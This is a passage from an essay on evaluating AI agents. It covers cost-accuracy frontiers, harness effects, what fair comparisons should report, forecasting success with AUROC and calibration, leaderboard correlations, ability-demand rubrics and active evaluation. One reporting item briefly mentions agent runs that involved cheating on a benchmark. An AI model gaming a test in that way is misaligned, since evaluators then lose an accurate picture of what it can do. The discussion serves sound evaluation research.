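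Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, drew such frontiers for nine models on nine suites of tasks, using 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. On one suite of scientific tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. (Newer models have since replaced both.) A buyer could run o4-mini five times for about the same money as one run of GPT-5. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, at least one of the five would succeed 79% of the time. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, and someone has to recognise the successful attempt, so the gain would be smaller, though it could still easily exceed GPT-5's three-point lead.

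Kapoor and colleagues found that asking for more reasoning lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. They also found that the harness, the software around the model, had a large effect on both accuracy and cost. Yet earlier researchers had rarely compared models with the same harness. Only two of the nine suites had results for four or more of the models on a single harness.

When one agent overtakes another on a public leaderboard, readers often can't tell whether the model, the scaffold or a larger budget made the difference. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, had results for 101 agents on 23 scaffolds when *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) collected its data. It gives less detail about the cost of each run than Kapoor and colleagues do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* makes the comparison easier, because it labels the scaffold and joins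 the points for one model at different levels of reasoning.

Cost depends on what the tester includes. ARC Prize uses the retail price of the model's services, which anyone can check, but companies set these prices for commercial reasons and can change them without changing the model. For its human testers, ARC Prize calculates a fee of about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and an electricity cost of about 0.067 cents to power a brain during the attempt, roughly 19,000 times less. Neither figure includes the cost of educating the person, and the bill for one test run doesn't show what it cost to train the model.

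### What a fair comparison has to fix or report

Someone who wants to compare two models should give them the same harness, tools, instructions, time limit and number of attempts. Someone who wants to compare two complete products should let each use its own software, and describe the result as a comparison of products. In either case, readers need to know several things that a bare score doesn't tell them:

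- The exact version of the model and the date. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another under the same name without notice.
- What the software did for the agent, including what it kept in memory and who wrote the tools. By default, ARC Prize gives models no extra tools, and it declares any exceptions.
- How the agent and its software were prepared for the tasks. Training data are usually secret, so a tester often has to rely on private tasks and on signs such as an unexpected gap between public and private scores.
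- How many attempts the agent had, and whether the score is the first, the best or the average. ARC Prize scores a single run.
- What the run cost, in tokens and time as well as money, and whether a limit cut it short. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, although all twelve costs that it lists for Astra are higher.
- How many runs involved cheating, with the score under each way of treating them.

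Ideally, a tester would report results at several budgets, because the ranking of two agents can change as the budget grows. For example, a clever but imperfect program will usually beat exhaustive search when both have ten minutes, but exhaustive search will do at least as well when both have ten years, if that is long enough to check every option.

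## What each measure predicts about untested environments

Most people who look up an agent's score want to know how the agent will do in an environment where nobody has tested it. We can therefore compare the measures by using each one to make forecasts and checking which come true, although the measures don't all forecast the same thing.

- An average over a suite is a forecast of the agent's score in a new environment, provided that the environment comes from the same pool as the suite. Universal intelligence is the same kind of forecast for an environment drawn at random with the weights 2^(−K).
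- A rating gives the probability of beating another rated agent, but only at the game in which both earned their ratings.
- If an agent averages 4 bits of optimisation power, the natural forecast is that about one random policy in 16 will do at least as well in the next environment. To turn that into an actual result, the tester has to run random policies there first.

We can try this on the running example by hiding one environment, ranking X, Y and Z by their results in the other two, and counting how many of the three pairs are in the right order for the hidden one. The ratings come from the separate game, so they give the order Z, X, Y whichever environment we hide.

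| Hidden environment | Average score | Total bits | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Auction | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Foraging | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The average gets six of the nine pairs right, while bits and ratings get three each. Guessing would get 4.5 on average. Bits do badly because X's result in the maze puts it first in the forecasts for the auction and the foraging task, where it comes last. No measure predicts X's win in the maze. The numbers are invented, so they don't show which measure is best in general, but a test on real agents would work the same way.

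### How to test a forecast

A forecast should not use any of the results it predicts. The test gets harder as the tester holds back more results. If only single questions are held back, the predictor has still seen many similar ones. Predicting results on a whole held-back task is harder, and predicting them on a whole benchmark is harder still. In a contest, the tester can hold back opponents. KataGo's rating would have failed such a test if the specialised attackers had been the opponents held back.

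A good forecast should give higher probabilities to tasks the agent succeeds on than to tasks it fails. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect predictor gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The forecast should also be calibrated, meaning, for example, that the agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks given a 70% forecast.

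A predictor can be well calibrated without distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent passes 70% of a suite, and we forecast a 70% chance of success on every further task of the same kind. These forecasts are well calibrated, but their AUROC is 0.5 because they give easy and hard tasks the same probability.

Ratings have a similar problem, since the order can be right while the gaps are wrong. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used AI judges to estimate the Elo ratings that language models would get from human voters. Replacing the judges' outright verdicts with probabilities cut the average error by 45–79% on data from LMArena, yet the ranking was hardly any better than before. (On French conversations, two of the judges became much worse at ranking.)

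The paper also predicted a range for the human rating of each of 52 held-out models. The ranges were meant to contain 90% of the ratings and contained 49 of the 52 (94%). Their median width was 87 points, compared with 328 when the judges gave outright verdicts. A model with an 87-point lead has an expected win rate of 62%, so even the narrower ranges are too wide to rank closely matched models.

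### When two leaderboards have the same order

Researchers often report how closely two leaderboards correlate instead of testing forecasts. The correlation may be high only because newer models do better on both, so it doesn't establish that both measure something real.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 language models by their results in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining.

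| Model | ARC-AGI-3, official harness | Rating over ten games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 147 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 222 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 248 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 313 |

The four models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1. But they were also released in that order, so anyone with a list of release dates could have made the same prediction.

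Release dates don't fully explain the ratings. GPT-5.5 has a rating of 284, well above its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, and the recent but very cheap GPT-6 Luna came last of the 39 models. A test score that predicted such reversals would be much more useful than one that only tracked release dates. To check whether a score does this, a researcher can compare models of similar age, or test whether the score predicts anything that the release date doesn't.

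Correlations can fall sharply when the models are closer in ability. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) scored language models by how consistently they judged contests between other models. The correlation between these scores and Chatbot Arena ratings was 0.91 across all models, but 0.74 within the weakest group, 0.76 within the middle group and 0.12 within the strongest. So consistency can tell a strong model from a weak one but is almost useless for choosing between the strongest. The invented example of general ability and task-specific strengths had the same pattern, with a correlation between two tasks of 0.9 when old and new models are mixed and 0.2 among leading models alone.

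A correlation is more informative when similar tests give different results. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with people's votes on answers in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a correlation above 0.80 with the votes, and some of the strongest correlations came from tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. Scores on Spanish benchmarks had no correlation with the votes on average, and some English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations because models that improved in Basque got worse in the other languages.

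The link is weaker in medicine, where *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) found a moderate correlation between multiple-choice medical tests and Chatbot Arena ratings, and a stronger one among larger models. The paper attributes the stronger correlation to larger models writing more coherent answers, which voters like. If so, part of the correlation comes from coherent writing rather than medical skill.

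A correlation near zero can be just as hard to interpret. *SlopBench* (2026) compared a mechanical score for repetitive AI writing with ratings from human votes on 18 models and found almost no association. It then simulated the same number of votes for 18 equally good models, and 90% of the simulated ratings fell between 1424 and 1577 by chance. Of the 18 real ratings, 15 were in that range. With so few votes, even a perfect mechanical score would probably have shown a weak correlation.

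### Forecasts from what a task demands

An average score doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to predict this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They rate every task by how much it demands of various abilities, and every model by how much demand it can meet.

The study used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Written rubrics define 18 kinds of demand, each on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other minds, five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes a competent person. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. For a multiple-choice question with four options, this number is 75%, the chance that a random guess is wrong.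 It is the study's closest equivalent to optimisation power, since a right answer to a four-option question is worth 2 bits.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to all the questions. To check its work, five people annotated a sample and then agreed on common answers. Before they conferred, their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with their common answers averaged 0.86.

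The next step is to estimate a model's abilities from its results. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for instance, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is above 3, so a failure is less likely to have another cause. They plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

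An ability of this kind is more stable than an average score. The preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 62% of the relevant questions on natural science correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If someone repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Adding other models doesn't change the ability either, whereas in item response theory new models can shift every model's estimate.

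Comparing a model's ability profile with a task's demand profile gives a rough forecast of its performance. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that typically demand 2, 1 and 0 in those abilities. It got 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it got 59.1%, slightly less than its 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH. GPQA demands less reasoning than those easier olympiad problems but much more scientific knowledge.

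A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what its scores predict. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of difficulty in the abilities it claimed to measure and made only low demands on other abilities. None did both well. MedCalcBench, which is supposed to test medical calculation, mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text.

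For exact forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor takes the 19 numbers that describe a question and returns the probability that its model will answer correctly. They compared these predictors with two alternatives that work from the question's text, one using standard numerical representations of words (embeddings) and the other a fine-tuned language model. The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. An error of 0.04 means forecasts were off by about four percentage points on average.

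| What the predictor had not seen | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the demand levels did, but it took 300 hours of training on a graphics processor for each language model, compared with four seconds for the demand levels. On unfamiliar material, the demand levels did better. On new benchmarks, the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, presumably because words that appeared in hard questions in one benchmark appeared in easy ones in another.

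GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict on familiar tasks with all three predictors. It had also annotated the questions, which may have made it easier to predict with the one predictor that used the annotations, but the other two didn't use them.

On new benchmarks, the demand levels beat the fine-tuned model by an average of 0.08 in AUROC for the nine models that don't reason at length before answering, but by only 0.02 for the six that do. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model Zhou and colleagues tested, the demand levels scored 0.710 and the fine-tuned model 0.704, though the demand levels were still much better calibrated, with an error of 0.015 against 0.095. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions to gaps in their data, including too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. This weakness matters more now than when they ran the study, because today's leading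 models reason at length. These models are also far stronger than o1, so a new version of the study would need much harder questions.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for the public, overstates these results. It claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the preprint, the AUROC for these two models was 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. The 88% may well be an AUROC, which is different from accuracy. For example, o1 answers 84% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecasts success for o1 has an accuracy of 84% but an AUROC of 0.5.

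Nearly all the questions are over after one answer, which is a bigger limitation for measuring agents. An agent in a maze or a negotiation has to act many times, and each action changes what it faces next. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't fully cover navigation and that more agentic tasks may need better automatic grading.

### Choosing what to test next

Testing every agent on every task is expensive, so a tester usually has to infer the full ranking from a sample. Lanctot and colleagues compared methods for doing this in their 2026 study of active evaluation, testing two agents on one task in each round.

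When they cared about the top three of eight agents, their measure of error put 5/7 of the weight on missing any of the three and 2/7 on getting the order of the three wrong. They averaged the error over 10,000 rounds, so a method did well if it found the right ranking early. Most methods chose tasks at random and differed only in how they turned scores into a ranking.

| Method | Synthetic, tasks mostly agree | Synthetic, tasks often disagree | Atari |
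|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Representative tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

The synthetic data had 50 tasks. When the agents' rankings were similar across tasks, several methods found the top three agents in the right order within 2,000 rounds, which is about ten scores for each agent on each task. When the rankings often differed, the best method treated tasks as voters, looked for a small group whose rankings represented the rest, and drew nearly all its tests from that group.

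On the Atari games, the plain average had an error of 0.242. A method that misses one of the top three agents in every round, but is otherwise correct, would have an error of 5/7 × 1/3, or 0.238. So the average probably had one wrong agent in its top three in nearly every round, and more data didn't help. Nash averaging did badly on both kinds of data, again because it concentrates on the hardest tasks.

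Soft Condorcet Optimization, the voting-based method that beat Elo on Atari, had an advantage in that comparison. It minimizes a smoothed count of the disagreements between a ranking and the results, and Lanctot and colleagues defined the correct order of the Atari agents in almost exactly the same way. Elo's result is more impressive because it came fairly close without this advantage.

Plomecka and colleagues choose opponents instead of tasks. Once results indicate with more than 95% confidence which of two models is better at a game, their scheduler starts scheduling fewer matches between them. They tested this on a past chess tournament in which 18 models had played 6,120 games. The scheduler needed only 1,462 games and ordered 1.1% of pairs differently from the full tournament, compared with 2.1% when the same number of games was spread evenly. It also found the same top five models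 as the full tournament in every run, while even spreading did so in 55% of runs.

They also simulated the arrival of new models by removing each of the 39 in turn and adding it back. With about a quarter of the usual games, the new model ranked an average of 1.3 places from its full-data rank, compared with 2.7 places when they spread the same number of games evenly. The ratings therefore did well on held-out agents.

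Neither study held back a whole game, so neither shows how well a ranking predicts results in a game that no agent has played. Results for one pair of models suggest that an overall rating could predict them poorly. In an early round of Plomecka and colleagues' ratings, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243, which implies an almost even match in any game. But Opus 5 won every board-game match-up except chess, with 54 wins, one draw and 13 losses, while Sol won at poker by 118 to 82 and at bargaining by eight to two, with 12 draws. Each model also wrote roughly two to three times as much reasoning as the other in the areas where it won, so effort may partly explain the difference.

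Descriptions of the games can supply some of the information that the overall rating leaves out. Fifteen AI researchers rated how much each of the ten games depends on six skills, such as planning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Plomecka and colleagues combined these ratings with the models' game results to give each model a skill profile. Opus 5 scores higher than Sol for planning and spatial reasoning, but lower for social reasoning and language. We would therefore expect Opus 5 to beat Sol at an unfamiliar board game and lose to it in an unfamiliar negotiation. A tester could check such forecasts by building the profiles from nine games and predicting the results of the tenth.

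The same approach could extend to real work. Zhou and colleagues' rubrics are based on an earlier set that other researchers applied to tasks from surveys of workers and databases of occupations. A company could annotate a sample of its own tasks, forecast which ones an agent will complete, and then compare the forecasts with what its staff accept. The forecasts would be worth the trouble only if they were more accurate than predictions based on the agent's average success rate on earlier tasks or on the assumption that the newest model will do best.
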